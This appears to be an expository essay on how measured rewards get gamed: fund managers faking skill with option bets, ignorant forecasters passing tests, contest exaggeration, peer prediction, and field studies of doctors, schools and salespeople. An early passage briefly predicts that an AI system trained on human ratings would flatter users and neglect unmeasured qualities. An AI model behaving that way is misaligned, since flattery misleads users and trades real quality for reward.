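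Even when distortion is inevitable, it can be very small. Suppose a task has two equally important dimensions, one of which is measured and carries a reward of 1, and quality on each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it. The best choice is to divide effort equally between them.

| λ | Effort on the unmeasured dimension | Loss to the principal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.1% |
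| 0.5 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 23% |

Wang and Huang acknowledge that the distortion also shrinks when work on a measured dimension improves an unmeasured one, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent.

Their second proposition uses the fifth axiom. If the number of dimensions grows with the square of the number of tools, and spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, it follows that the measured share of dimensions falls towards zero. They then claim that distortion must grow, because it always rises as coverage falls. The first proposition doesn't establish that premise, and it is false in their model. When no dimensions are measured, the agent's weights are proportional to the principal's, so nothing is distorted. With λ = 0.5 and a reward of 1 on the measured dimension, the principal loses 5% when the evaluation covers one dimension of two,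 but only 0.05% when it covers one of a thousand. If the reward on that single dimension rises to 1,000, the loss is 94%. The loss therefore depends on the size of the reward on what is measured, as well as on how much the evaluation leaves out.

The model is more useful for predicting the direction of a distortion. Wang and Huang divide the agent's weight on each quality by the principal's, and predict that the agent will put too much effort into qualities the reward overvalues. For example, if human raters struggle to tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a pleasing but wrong one, a system trained on their ratings should flatter its users. Wang and Huang also predict that giving the same AI model more tools will make it do worse on unmeasured qualities. They suggest an experiment to test this but do not report running one.

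## Can a short track record tell skill from luck?

Investors, employers and contest organisers use scores to decide whom to trust, which gives people without ability a reason to produce a record that looks like skill. Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, prove that unskilled fund managers can always do this, so no payment scheme based only on past returns can reward skilled managers while screening out unskilled ones.

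### How to copy a skilled manager

The argument concerns hedge funds, lightly regulated investment funds that often tell investors their returns but not how they earned them. They usually charge "two and twenty", which is 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any return above a benchmark such as the interest on government bonds. In an earlier version of the argument, *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007), Foster and Young call a manager unskilled if the manager has no way to beat the benchmark on average, and skilled if the manager beats it by a fixed percentage every year.

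Suppose the skilled manager beats the benchmark by 10% a year. An unskilled manager with $100 million can report the same result by selling insurance against an unlikely event:

1. The manager picks an event with a probability of 1 in 11, such as a share index closing below a certain level on a certain day, and sells options that pay $110 million in total if it happens.
2. The fair price of these options is $10 million. The fund now holds $110 million, exactly enough to pay the buyers.
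3. If the event doesn't happen, the manager keeps the $110 million and puts it in the benchmark for the rest of the year. If it does happen, the fund pays out everything and closes.

The average result is 10/11 × $110 million = $100 million, so the trade adds nothing. It can take as little as one day a year, and the manager making it doesn't need to know how the skilled manager earns the real returns.

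A fair bet can multiply the fund by x with probability 1/x and lose everything otherwise. A series of such bets that multiplies the fund by F overall succeeds with probability 1/F. By Markov's inequality, no unskilled strategy does better at fair prices. A fund can't be worth less than nothing, so if it had more than a 1/F chance of reaching F times the benchmark, its average value would exceed the benchmark, and the manager would be skilled by definition.

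A spotless record of 10% a year therefore has a 62% chance (1/1.1⁵) of lasting five years and a 39% chance of lasting ten. The chance that a rare failure never appears in a test is calculated the same way, but here the manager chose to take on the risk of failure and made money by doing so.

A perfect ten-year record multiplies the odds that a manager is skilled by only 2.6. If ten managers in a hundred are skilled and the rest copy them, about 45 will have perfect records after ten years, and only 22% of them will be skilled. It takes about 23 years for skilled managers to make up half of those with perfect records.

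The copier collects the skilled manager's fee only if the fund survives, with probability 1/x in each period. But the average value of the copier's fund is lower by the same factor, so the copier's expected fee is at least as large a share of the expected fund as the skilled manager's. For a fund that starts with $100 million when bonds pay 5%, Foster and Young calculate expected earnings over ten years of more than $40 million for the copier and more than $80 million for the skilled manager. They treat a fee of 4.4% of the fund's opening value as 4.4% of its closing value. Correcting this gives about $42 million for the copier and $74 million for the skilled manager.

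The theorem assumes that fees are never negative and that managers can trade options at market prices. It shows how much a copier could earn, but not how many copiers exist. Foster and Young cite evidence that many hedge funds have returns like those of option sellers, but note that this doesn't prove intent. Some managers may mistake a run of luck for talent. Investors lose the same amount either way, and the returns alone don't show whether a manager is gaming or self-deceived.

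### Late bonuses, clawbacks and penalties

A common safeguard is the high-water mark, under which a manager earns a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak. It doesn't stop a copier who keeps the money in bonds from earning bonuses, because the fund reaches a new peak every year until it collapses.

Postponing the bonus for ten years does more, though not enough. In the same example, the final bonus is $43.3 million if the fund survives. *The Hedge Fund Game* gives this as the expected value, but its own formula also multiplies by the chance of survival, which gives an expected bonus of about $16.7 million. The copier also collects the yearly 2% fees. A longer delay doesn't reduce the expected bonus to nothing, because the fake returns compound as fast as the chance of survival falls. A clawback that recovers all earlier bonuses after a collapse has much the same effect as postponing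 them.

Requiring managers to hold a stake in the fund leaves the ratio of the copier's expected final wealth to the skilled manager's at 1/F, even though it seems to give managers more to lose. The copier's bets are fair, so the stake neither gains nor loses on average. A manager may also be able to cancel the stake's risk with private trades elsewhere.

Foster and Young consider penalties the best approach in theory. Suppose a manager must deposit an amount δ, which is forfeited if the fund fails, and receives a fee φ if the fund multiplies by F relative to the benchmark. A skilled manager could have invested the deposit privately and gained δ(F − 1), so the job is worth taking only if

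φ > δ(F − 1).

The copier earns the fee with probability 1/F and loses the deposit otherwise, and so takes the job if φ/F > δ(1 − 1/F). Multiplying by F gives φ > δ(F − 1), which is also the skilled manager's condition, so any penalty harsh enough to deter the copier deters the skilled manager too. With a deposit of $10 million and ten years of 10% excess returns, both managers require a fee of at least $15.9 million.

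This depends on two assumptions. The copier must be risk-neutral, although Foster and Young point out that a cautious copier can run several funds with independent bets and earn close to the average. The skilled manager must also be able to earn the same returns on private money. If a strategy works only with very large sums, the skilled manager gives up less by making the deposit, and some penalties would then keep out copiers but not skilled managers.

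*Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* makes an exception for transparency about positions and strategies. An investor can distinguish two funds with identical returns if they can see that one of them owes $110 million if the share index falls. A list of holdings on a single day may not be enough, because a manager can reproduce the effect of an option by trading ordinary assets according to a rule, which the investor also has to know.

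### How long the record must be

*A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) turns the 1/F bound into a statistical test. An investor can reject "no skill" at significance level p only if the fund has grown by a factor of at least 1/p, after adjusting its returns for the risk-free interest rate and market movements. The usual 5% level requires twentyfold growth, which takes about 31 years at 10% a year.

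Standard tests are much easier to pass because they assume that the returns so far show everything that could happen. To demonstrate the problem, Foster and colleagues built a fake fund that held the American share index and raised its return by 2% every six months with a bet that had about a 2% chance of losing everything. The usual test gave the fund a t-statistic of 17, and anything above 2 normally counts as significant. Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company known for its long success, scored only 3.9. The new test gave the fake fund a p-value of 0.14 and Berkshire one of 0.013.

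The test is less likely than the usual one to detect real skill. A more sensitive version calculates what would have happened if an investor had borrowed money to buy more of the fund. If the logarithms of returns follow a bell curve, as finance models usually assume, and the calculation uses the ideal amount of borrowing, this version's chance of detecting real skill is at most about 20–25 percentage points lower than the best test's at strict significance levels between 0.001 and 0.00001. It lowers Berkshire's p-value to 0.00095. But people study Berkshire because it did well, and if it is the best of 500 shares, the corrected p-value is 0.475, which is far from significant.

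### Forecasters who know nothing

Forecasters who know nothing can do even better than fund managers who copy others. Suppose someone claims to know the probability of rain on each of the next n days, given the weather until then. A tester fixes a rule for accepting or rejecting such claims, which must accept a true claim at least 95% of the time, whatever the true probabilities are. Sandroni (2003), in *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts*, proved that a forecaster who knows nothing can then pass with at least 95% probability, whatever the weather turns out to be.

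A forecaster who knows nothing can pass a one-day test by giving a 50% chance of rain. That might be the true probability, so the tester has to accept the forecast whether it rains or not. A longer record can be treated as a game in which the forecaster picks a claim and an opponent picks the weather. If the forecaster knew the odds with which the opponent picks each sequence of weather, they could report those odds truthfully and pass at least 95% of the time. The forecaster can do equally well without knowing the odds, by the minimax theorem of game theory, if they choose a claim at random with suitable probabilities.

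The theorem covers any finite number of days, so a longer record doesn't solve the problem. The higher the required return, the less chance a fund manager has of faking it, because the market sets the price of each bet. The tester has no outside standard like market prices and compares the forecaster's claims only with the weather.

The forecaster must know the test beforehand and be able to work out the right mixture. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, describe a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing only by solving problems thought to be too hard for any practical computer. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, extend the negative result to unlimited records, as long as each day's verdict depends only on the forecasts and outcomes so far. Dekel and Feinberg (2006), in *Non-Bayesian Testing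 of a Stochastic Prediction*, found tests that ignorant forecasters can't be sure of passing, but there is no limit on how long a record these tests may need.

Comparing forecasters with each other works in a fixed, finite time. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) considers two forecasters, one of whom knows the true probabilities. The tester compares how much probability each gave to what actually happened. The chance that the ignorant forecaster gave it at least F times as much probability as the knowledgeable one did is at most 1/F, by the same inequality that limits the fund manager. The tester can therefore identify the knowledgeable forecaster unless the other's forecasts were also nearly right on all but a few days. If neither knows the true probabilities, the test shows at most which one did better.

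### Prizes for the best forecast

A forecasting contest that rewards only the top score gives people a reason to misreport. The usual quadratic score for a forecast y is 1 − (y − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone paid in proportion to this score does best on average by reporting their true belief. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows that this incentive can fail when only the best score wins. Ann thinks an event has a probability of 80%, and Bob thinks 90%. If both report honestly, Ann wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, so she thinks her chance of winning is 80%. Her expected score falls only from 0.84 to 0.8175.

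Ann needs a good idea of what Bob will report. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), as summarised by Witkowski and colleagues, modelled two strategic forecasters who care partly about their score and partly about winning. The more the forecasters care about winning, the more they typically want to report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the ones they believe. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results said he had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

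With more questions, large exaggerations no longer improve an entrant's chance of winning, but small ones still do. In a contest with 100 entrants, where each event independently has an 80% probability and 99 entrants report exactly that, the remaining entrant wins 1% of the time by honestly reporting 80% too.

| Questions | Chance of winning by reporting 100% | Chance of winning by reporting 81% |
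|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 11% | 38% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 46% |

The entrant who reports 81% on a hundred questions wins whenever at least 81 of the events happen. Real rivals disagree with each other and are less predictable, which weakens the incentive to exaggerate. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) shows that two contestants report almost honestly, even though the top score wins, when both think they have a chance and are uncertain enough about the result. This is most likely when there are not too many questions. Exaggeration doesn't always hurt the organiser. In one model that Witkowski and colleagues cite, a simple average of gamed forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones, although better ways of combining forecasts can make use of honest reports.

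Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner always makes honesty strictly best. A forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, but a fixed rule can only turn them into a finite number of patterns of winning and losing, so some false report must do as well as the true one. They therefore choose the winner by lottery. With n forecasters and one question, each has a winning probability of

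1/n + (own score − average score of the others)/n.

The forecaster's own report doesn't affect the others' scores, so the best way to raise this probability is to raise one's own expected score by reporting honestly. Under this rule, Ann has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports 80% and 49.4% if she reports 95%. With several questions, the organiser can draw one at random and run the lottery on that, which again makes honest reporting the best strategy.

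This contest is a poor way to find the best forecaster, though. With n forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so a perfect forecaster among a hundred wins at most 2% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for two forecasters and one question, no other contest that rewards honest reporting picks the better forecaster more often, provided that it treats entrants alike, responds smoothly to their reports and always favours the more accurate one.

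Their second contest runs a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The chance that the best forecaster wins the prize approaches 100% as the number of independent questions grows. Forecasters still do best by reporting honestly if they also believe that the result of one question gives no information about the others. But the best forecaster's chance of winning can rise very slowly. If every event has a probability of 80% and one forecaster reports 80% while the other reports 90%, the better one needs about 27,000 questions to have a 95% chance of winning. Adding up the scores instead would take about 170 questions, if the forecasters still reported 80% and 90%.

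### Paying people by comparing their answers

Unlike the methods above, peer prediction doesn't need to know what actually happened. It is a family of payment schemes for questions that nobody can check, such as whether a restaurant is good, and it pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's. Paying for simple agreement would encourage everyone to give the most popular answer. Better schemes reward informative patterns of agreement, but earlier ones had to learn those patterns from many answers. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) presents a scheme that doesn't need to learn them. It works with two people and 2C questions, where C is the number of possible answers, so four yes/no questions are enough.

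The organiser splits the four questions into two pairs. For each pair, the organiser counts how often both people say yes (a), only the first does (b), only the second does (c) and neither does (d), and calculates

D = ad − bc.

D is the determinant of a two-by-two table of answers. Each person's payment is D for the first pair times D for the second. Someone who says yes to everything gets nothing, because c and d are both zero. If both people answer yes and then no in each pair, D is 1 both times and they are each paid 1. If one of them reverses every answer, D is −1 both times and the payment is still 1.

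The average of D is proportional to the determinant of the true joint probabilities of the two people's answers. Distorting one person's answers in a consistent way multiplies this determinant by a number between −1 and 1. Because the two pairs contain different questions, the expected payment is proportional to the determinant squared, so any distortion other than relabelling the answers makes it smaller. Suppose two people each say yes half the time and agree on 80% of questions when both are honest. The expected payment is then 0.09, and it falls to 0.058 if one of them replaces a fifth of their answers with coin tosses.

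*More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) credits Kong with the first scheme that uses finitely many tasks and in which no other strategy earns more than honesty on average, whatever the other person does. If the other person is honest and the two people's true answers are related, honesty earns strictly more than any strategy except relabelling the answers. The questions must be independent and look alike beforehand, and each person must use the same strategy on all of them, which is a reasonable assumption if each person gets them in a separate random order. People must also not communicate, because if they agree to answer according to the first letter of each question, for example, their answers can match without anyone reading further.

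Kong's proof also assumes that answering honestly takes no effort. A person whose answers are compared with those of someone who isn't trying has no reason to try either. This makes the scheme better suited to opinions people already have than to work such as grading essays, although Kong uses grading as an example of how to evaluate people.

The payments are very noisy. In the example with 80% agreement, two honest people get nothing 88% of the time, and about 1% of the time the payment is −1. The incentive therefore depends on people being risk-neutral. With at least three informative people whose answers are independent once the true answer is known, those who give better answers also score higher on average. Four questions can be enough to make honesty the best strategy, but ranking people reliably takes many more, and the number grows as the difference in quality shrinks.

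## Observational studies of people paid on few cases or short periods

### Doctors graded on a few dozen patients

In the 1990s, many American insurers and medical groups graded individual doctors on the costs and health of their patients, and a doctor with a bad grade could lose a contract. *The Unreliability of Individual Physician “Report Cards”* (Hofer, Hayward and colleagues, 1999) examined how informative such grades are, using data on 3,642 people with type 2 diabetes and their 232 doctors at a university clinic, a group of private practices and a large health maintenance organisation (HMO), an insurer that in this case employed its own doctors. Diabetes should suit such grading because it is common and expensive, and good care is known to make a difference.

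They compared the doctors on hospital stays and clinic visits and, at the HMO only, on laboratory costs and HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. After adjusting for the patients' age, income, education, other illnesses and general health, they estimated that differences between doctors accounted for 4% of the remaining variation between patients in visits, 3.3% in HbA1c, 2.6% in laboratory costs and 1% in hospital stays. The rest came from chance and unrecorded differences between patients.

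With a share of 4%, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.40 for a grade based on 16 patients, the average in the study. A reliability of 0.80, often considered the minimum for decisions about individuals, takes about 100 patients. The median primary care doctor at the HMO had 29 patients with diabetes, enough for a reliability of 0.55. None of the more than 250 doctors there had more than 85, so none had enough for a reliability of 0.80. For hospital stays, a reliable grade would take at least 300 patients.

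Raw averages also lead people to overestimate what better doctors could achieve. Doctors at the 90th percentile of laboratory costs seemed to spend $113 more per patient each year than those at the 10th, but Hofer and colleagues put the difference at about $40 after allowing for chance. The same adjustment reduced the gap in average HbA1c from 2 percentage points to 0.7.

These figures come from three sites and one disease, and doctors may differ more in specific actions than in overall results. Hofer and colleagues cite a study in which differences between doctors accounted for up to 24% of the variation in how well patients on the heart drug digoxin were managed. But in that study, doctors who did well on one guideline were no more likely to do well on another, so an overall grade would again have been unreliable. A grade on a single guideline covers only the few patients it applies to.

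### Dropping the worst patients

Hofer and colleagues also simulated case selection. They graded the HMO's doctors on their patients' HbA1c in 1991, leaving out doctors with fewer than four patients in the study, and picked the worst tenth. They removed these doctors' patients whose 1991 results were among the worst 5% overall, only one to three per doctor, and replaced them with patients with average 1991 results. They then calculated the grades for 1992.

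Most of the doctors moved from the bottom to better than average. About half of the improvement was regression to the mean, the usual recovery after a year of bad luck. Hofer and colleagues measured this by calculating the 1992 grades without removing any patients. The other half came from the change of patients. Full adjustment for age, illness and social background didn't prevent this gain, because a patient's HbA1c in one year predicted the next year's result better than all these characteristics or the doctor's identity did.

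A rough calculation shows how much a few patients can affect a doctor's average. Suppose a doctor has 20 patients, two of whom have an HbA1c 4 points above average and will stay that high. Replacing them with average patients lowers the doctor's average by 0.4 points, more than half of the true gap between a doctor at the 10th percentile and one at the 90th. To get the same improvement through better treatment, the doctor would have to lower every patient's HbA1c by 0.4 points.

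The simulation shows that doctors could have gained from dropping patients, but not that any did. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) studied whether hospitals and surgeons selected patients after New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery in the early 1990s. They used national Medicare data to compare changes in these two states with changes elsewhere. They concluded that publishing the rates led hospitals and surgeons to avoid severely ill patients, although it also improved the matching of patients to hospitals. On balance, spending rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients.

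Other researchers disagree about New York. Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) found that older patients there did not lose access to bypass surgery or leave the state for it more often, and that death rates after the operation fell faster than in the rest of the country. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because death rates after surgery also fall if surgeons turn away the sickest patients. Those rates therefore can't show whether care improved. Dranove and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by following everyone who had a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. Their conclusion assumes that, without report cards, heart patients in the two states would have followed the same trend as those elsewhere, and their study covers only the first few years.

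### Small schools at the top and bottom

In the 1990s, American states began to reward and penalise schools on a large scale for their test results. California alone spent almost $700 million on such rewards in 2001, including bonuses of up to $25,000 per teacher. Kane and Staiger (2002), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, analysed several years of results from North Carolina and the first awards in California.

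The median American elementary school had 69 pupils per grade, and differences between schools made up only 10 to 15% of the variation in pupils' scores. The 95% confidence interval for such a school's average score ran from about the 25th to the 75th percentile of schools its size.

Many states rewarded improvement from one year to the next, which is even harder to measure. Suppose a school's true quality never changes and its scores vary only through luck, by u₀, u₁ and u₂ in three successive years. Its score changes by u₁ − u₀ and then by u₂ − u₁. Because u₁ has opposite signs in the two changes, the correlation between them is −0.5. If all changes were lasting and unrelated to each other, the correlation would be zero. For fourth-grade maths in North Carolina it was −0.37, from which Kane and Staiger infer that 74% of the variation in yearly changes was temporary.

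Each year, North Carolina also honoured the 25 schools whose pupils had gained most. Average gains did not differ between small and large schools, but gains varied more than four times as much among the smallest tenth of schools as among the largest tenth. As a result, 27.7% of the smallest schools made the top 25 at least once in four years, and they were 23 times as likely to make it as the largest. Small schools also received nearly all the state's assistance teams for schools with very poor results. Staff at a large school had little to gain from working harder for an award they would almost never win. Kane and Staiger expect staff to learn this over time, though they don't measure whether large schools made less effort.

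A low target puts small schools at a disadvantage because their scores vary more by chance. Most California schools exceeded the state's target, so larger random swings mainly made a school more likely to miss it. A school also had to meet a target for each large ethnic or disadvantaged group of pupils. If each of four groups has an independent 80% chance of success, all four succeed only 41% of the time. Among the smallest fifth of schools, the most diverse were about half as likely to win an award as those with a single group, even though their scores had risen slightly more (36.0 points against 33.4). A district could therefore have improved its chances of winning awards by segregating its schools, although Kane and Staiger don't report that any district did.

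An early version of the federal No Child Left Behind Act would have penalised any school that failed to improve every year. Between 1994 and 1999, the share of North Carolina pupils who were proficient in maths rose from 55% to 70%, and reading improved too. Yet more than 98% of schools would have failed under the proposed rule because they did not improve in both subjects five years in a row. Congress rewrote the rule after an analysis by Kane, Staiger and a colleague.

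These are mostly effects of random error, but Kane and Staiger also review evidence of neglect and gaming. Kentucky tested science in fourth grade and maths in fifth, and teachers spent much more time on each subject in the grade where it was tested. In Chicago, Jacob and Levitt looked for classes with suspiciously similar answers and scores that jumped one year and dropped the next. They estimated that cheating by teachers or administrators affected 4 to 5% of elementary school classroom scores. A school can also raise its average if weak pupils miss the test. Massachusetts and Colorado removed this advantage by counting absent pupils as having failed.

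Kane and Staiger still think accountability may be worthwhile. They estimate that raising a fourth-grader's test scores by one standard deviation is worth between $90,000 and $215,000 in later wages. California paid an average of $122 per pupil to elementary schools that improved by at least 0.03 standard deviations, a gain that would be worth $2,700 to $6,400 by the same estimate. Even if much of the measured improvement is luck or coaching, the rest could cover the cost.

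This argument holds only if at least some of the higher scores reflect learning that employers value. In Kentucky, fourth-grade maths scores rose four times as much on the state's own test as on a national test that carried no rewards. North Carolina's scores rose quickly on the national test, but no faster after the state introduced financial rewards in 1997 than before. A true gain of 0.01 to 0.02 standard deviations would justify California's spending, but Kane and Staiger concede that researchers may never be able to detect an effect that small. How far readers accept their case therefore depends on how strongly those readers already believe that incentives improve teaching.

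### Sales moved across the end of a quarter

Companies often pay salespeople according to what they sell in a quarter, although most customers would buy at some point anyway. Larkin's *Paying $30,000 for a Gold Star* describes a typical scheme at a large business software vendor, where the commission rate rises with the salesperson's total for the quarter. A salesperson with no other sales that quarter earns 2% on a $250,000 deal, or $5,000, while one who has already sold more than $6 million earns 24%, or $60,000.

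A salesperson who expects one very large deal therefore wants to close as many smaller ones as possible in the same quarter, and can offer discounts to do so. At this vendor, salespeople could cut prices by 20% without asking anyone. A salesperson who sells the $250,000 package for $200,000 in the same quarter as the large deal still earns a $48,000 commission on it. Compared with a full-price sale in a quarter with no other deals, the vendor receives $50,000 less from the customer and pays the salesperson $43,000 more.

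Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, measured how much this gaming of deal timing cost a vendor with such a scheme, probably the same one. Kwak (2014), who had worked for two software companies, gives the details in a blog post, *The Cost of Comp Plans*. The data covered almost 8,000 deals, averaging about $350,000, by 412 salespeople over seven years. For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later, and compared this with the discount. Salespeople agreed to much lower prices in the quarters when they earned more by closing a deal, and the mispricing cost the vendor 6 to 8% of its revenue.

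One reader of Kwak's post, who reported 25 years in the industry, blamed the discounts on managers who want to meet the firm's quarterly targets and must approve the biggest discounts. That could explain why discounts are common at the end of a quarter, but it doesn't easily explain why they would follow the commission each salesperson stood to gain, which is the comparison Larkin made. Larkin also checked whether the results arose because the vendor charged different customers different prices, and found that they did not.

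The 6 to 8% is only the cost of the distortion, so the vendor would not necessarily have earned more under a different scheme. As Kwak points out, rising commission rates may also make people work harder. They may especially attract overconfident salespeople, who put in extra effort for high rates they are unlikely to reach.

A non-cash annual prize can pull sales forward even when a quarterly commission gives salespeople a reason to delay them. The vendor in *Paying $30,000 for a Gold Star* admitted the top 10% of each year's sellers to a club, whose main benefits were a short trip, an email from the chief executive and a gold star on their business cards. Some salespeople near the cut-off had to choose between closing a deal in the fourth quarter, which would help them get into the club, and waiting until the next quarter for a higher commission. From these choices, Larkin estimated that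 the average salesperson in this position valued membership at about $27,000.

Oyer found the same pattern across manufacturing in *The Effect of Sales Incentives on Business Seasonality*. After allowing for the ordinary seasons, manufacturers sold more at the end of their fiscal year, and less at the beginning, than in the middle. In many industries, prices were also substantially lower towards the end of the fiscal year, though not by enough to explain the whole increase in sales.

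Company totals can't show who caused a year-end rise in sales, since both executives and salespeople have annual targets. They also don't separate sales moved from the next year, which gain the firm nothing, from extra sales made by working harder before the deadline. A dip after the year end suggests that people moved sales, but it can look deeper than it is if the firm also pays quarterly bonuses, because peaks at the end of each quarter raise the average with which the dip is compared.

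In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) studied a federal US job training programme. Agencies earned awards for meeting yearly targets, such as the share of trainees who had a job on the day they formally left the programme, and had some freedom to choose that day. Courty and Marschke found that agencies used this freedom to report outcomes when doing so helped them win an award, and estimated that this gaming made the training itself less effective.

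Managers with quotas can also game the people they supervise. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, used pay records from 244 firms to study sales managers who were close to their own quota. These managers had a personal reason to keep weak salespeople and lower their quotas. Benson estimates that this motive explains 13 to 15% of decisions to retain poor performers or adjust their quotas.

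Short-term thresholds can still raise output. In *Kinks as Goals*, Kuhn and Yu (2021) studied small retail teams that earned a bonus for reaching a daily sales level and higher commission rates above several further levels. Teams sold more on days when one of these levels was within reach. Their sales often ended up at or near the points where the commission rate rose, even though a higher rate should encourage a team to continue. The paper's title suggests that this happened because the teams treated these points as goals.

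### A firm that replaced bonuses with commissions

Most of these studies observe a single payment scheme, but Kishore, Rao and colleagues (2013) compared two in *Bonuses Versus Commissions*. They persuaded a pharmaceutical firm in an emerging economy to change its scheme, then compared the 18 months before October 2008 with the 18 months after, using more than 14,000 monthly observations from 458 sales territories. Under the old scheme, salespeople got a fixed bonus of about 2.5% of their quota if they reached it within the quarter. Under the new one, they got 8.33% of all sales above 70% of the old quota. Someone who sold exactly the old quota would earn the same under both, because 8.33% of 30% is 2.5%.

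Kishore and colleagues estimate that the switch from bonuses to commissions raised sales per person by about 24%, with the largest gains in the weakest territories. Only 14% of salespeople reached their quarterly quota under the bonus scheme, so most had little reason to make an extra effort. After the switch, when quotas were lower, 60% reached theirs.

The figure of 24% is uncertain. All the territories switched in the same month and there was no control group, so statistical adjustments can't separate the new scheme's effect from the effects of other changes at that time. Kishore and colleagues avoided a control group because they feared people would behave differently if they saw colleagues on another scheme. Unadjusted quarterly sales per person rose by only 10%, in a market that had been growing at double-digit rates for a decade. The estimate also adjusts for each territory's quota,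 which the switch had lowered. Without that adjustment, the estimate more than doubles. The new scheme also paid more than the old one for almost every level of sales above 70% of the old quota, and average incentive pay more than doubled, though it remained only about 1% of sales.

The evidence on timing is stronger because it comes from comparing territories under the same scheme that had made different progress towards their quota. If salespeople merely work less in the last month of a quarter, sales should return to normal the next month, but if they delay orders, sales should rise above normal. The table converts the regression results into percentage differences from a territory's usual sales.

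| Sales after two months of the quarter | Bonus: last month | Bonus: month after | Commission: last month | Commission: month after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota already reached | −34% | +36% | +32% | +5% |
| Two thirds of quota or more | +16% | no clear change | +10% | no clear change |
| One third to two thirds | +5% | −11% | +5% | no clear change |
| Less than one third | −27% | +18% | −17% | no clear change |

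Under the bonus scheme, salespeople who had already reached the quota, or had no hope of reaching it, seem to have held orders back for the next quarter. Those who could still reach it with effort brought orders forward. The pattern largely disappeared under commissions. This suggests that it did not arise only because pharmacies that had stocked up early in the quarter ordered less in its last month, since that should happen under either scheme. The most extreme situations were rare, with a territory having reached its quota before the last month of the quarter in only about 2% of the monthly observations.

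Whether salespeople game the timing of sales also depends on what they sell. Kishore and colleagues contrast their results with earlier research on office equipment sales, which found no such gaming. Those contracts were large and involved long negotiations, so salespeople couldn't easily change when they closed. The salespeople in Kishore and colleagues' study took small, frequent orders from pharmacies and knew the owners well.

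Commissions also led salespeople to neglect work that brought no immediate sales. Visits to pharmacies produced orders right away, while visits to doctors might lead to prescriptions later. After the switch from bonuses to commissions, average visits to doctors fell from 10.1 to 7.9 a day, and visits to pharmacies rose from 4.9 to 6.7. The difference was greatest once salespeople had reached their quota. Under the bonus scheme, further sales that quarter earned them nothing, so their daily visits to doctors rose from 8.0 to 13.0. Under commissions, every sale still earned them money, and visits to doctors fell from 8.5 to 6.9.

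This qualifies the theoretical case for linear pay. A threshold scheme wastes effort and distorts timing, but it also creates periods when no measured task earns people more, and they may spend that time on something useful. It is unclear whether the firm lost anything from the missing visits to doctors. Its managers believed that these visits built future demand, but Kishore and colleagues found no effect on sales in the same month and didn't measure effects over several years. Salespeople also reported their own visits, subject to random checks.

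### What the remedies cost

Pooling several years of results reduces random error without requiring new tests. Kane and Staiger found that a well-weighted average of past scores explained more than twice as much of the variation in schools' future results as a single year's scores did. A simple average achieved more than half of this improvement. The best weights depend on the school's size and how quickly its real quality changes. In North Carolina, 10 to 15% of teachers left their school each year, so old scores partly reflected the work of people who had gone.

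In a three-year average, a good year raises the current score by only a third as much as it would if that year were scored alone. It also counts in the next two years' scores, so a teacher who stays may eventually receive the full reward, while one who leaves does not. Kane and Staiger would preserve the short-term incentive by rewarding schools for doing better than their past results predict. But success then raises the standard for later years, which can discourage people from doing too well. Kishore and colleagues looked for this "ratcheting" and found none in the pharmaceutical firm, which left the latest quarter's results out of its formula for the next quota.

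Pooling several years of data works less well for doctors than for schools. A school tests a new group of children in each grade every year, but a doctor sees many of the same patients from year to year. Since a patient's results in one year strongly predict the next year's, three years of data on 29 patients contain much less information than one year of data on 87 different patients.

Hofer and colleagues reduced the apparent difference in laboratory costs from $113 to $40 by using shrinkage, the correction towards the average that Smith and Winkler propose. Suppose the patients of two doctors each make two more clinic visits a year than average. If the doctor accounts for 4% of the variation in visits, the score of a doctor with 29 patients has a reliability of 0.55, and the best estimate of that doctor's own effect is 1.1 visits. For a doctor with eight patients, the reliability is 0.25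 and the estimate is 0.5 visits.

These estimates are more accurate on average, but a very bad doctor with few patients will look nearly normal. If pay depends on the shrunken score, the doctor with eight patients also earns less than half as much as the other for the same average improvement. Shrinkage doesn't remove the incentive to drop patients, because it reduces the rewards for dropping them and for treating them better by the same factor. It also doesn't change the ranking of doctors with equally many patients, so an insurer that always penalises the bottom tenth may still penalise mostly the same doctors.

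Hofer and colleagues suggest that insurers may have to adjust for each patient's earlier results to reduce the incentive to drop patients. A doctor would then gain less by replacing a patient with high HbA1c, because insurers would already have allowed for a high result. But a doctor who has kept a patient healthy for years would get little credit for continuing to do so.

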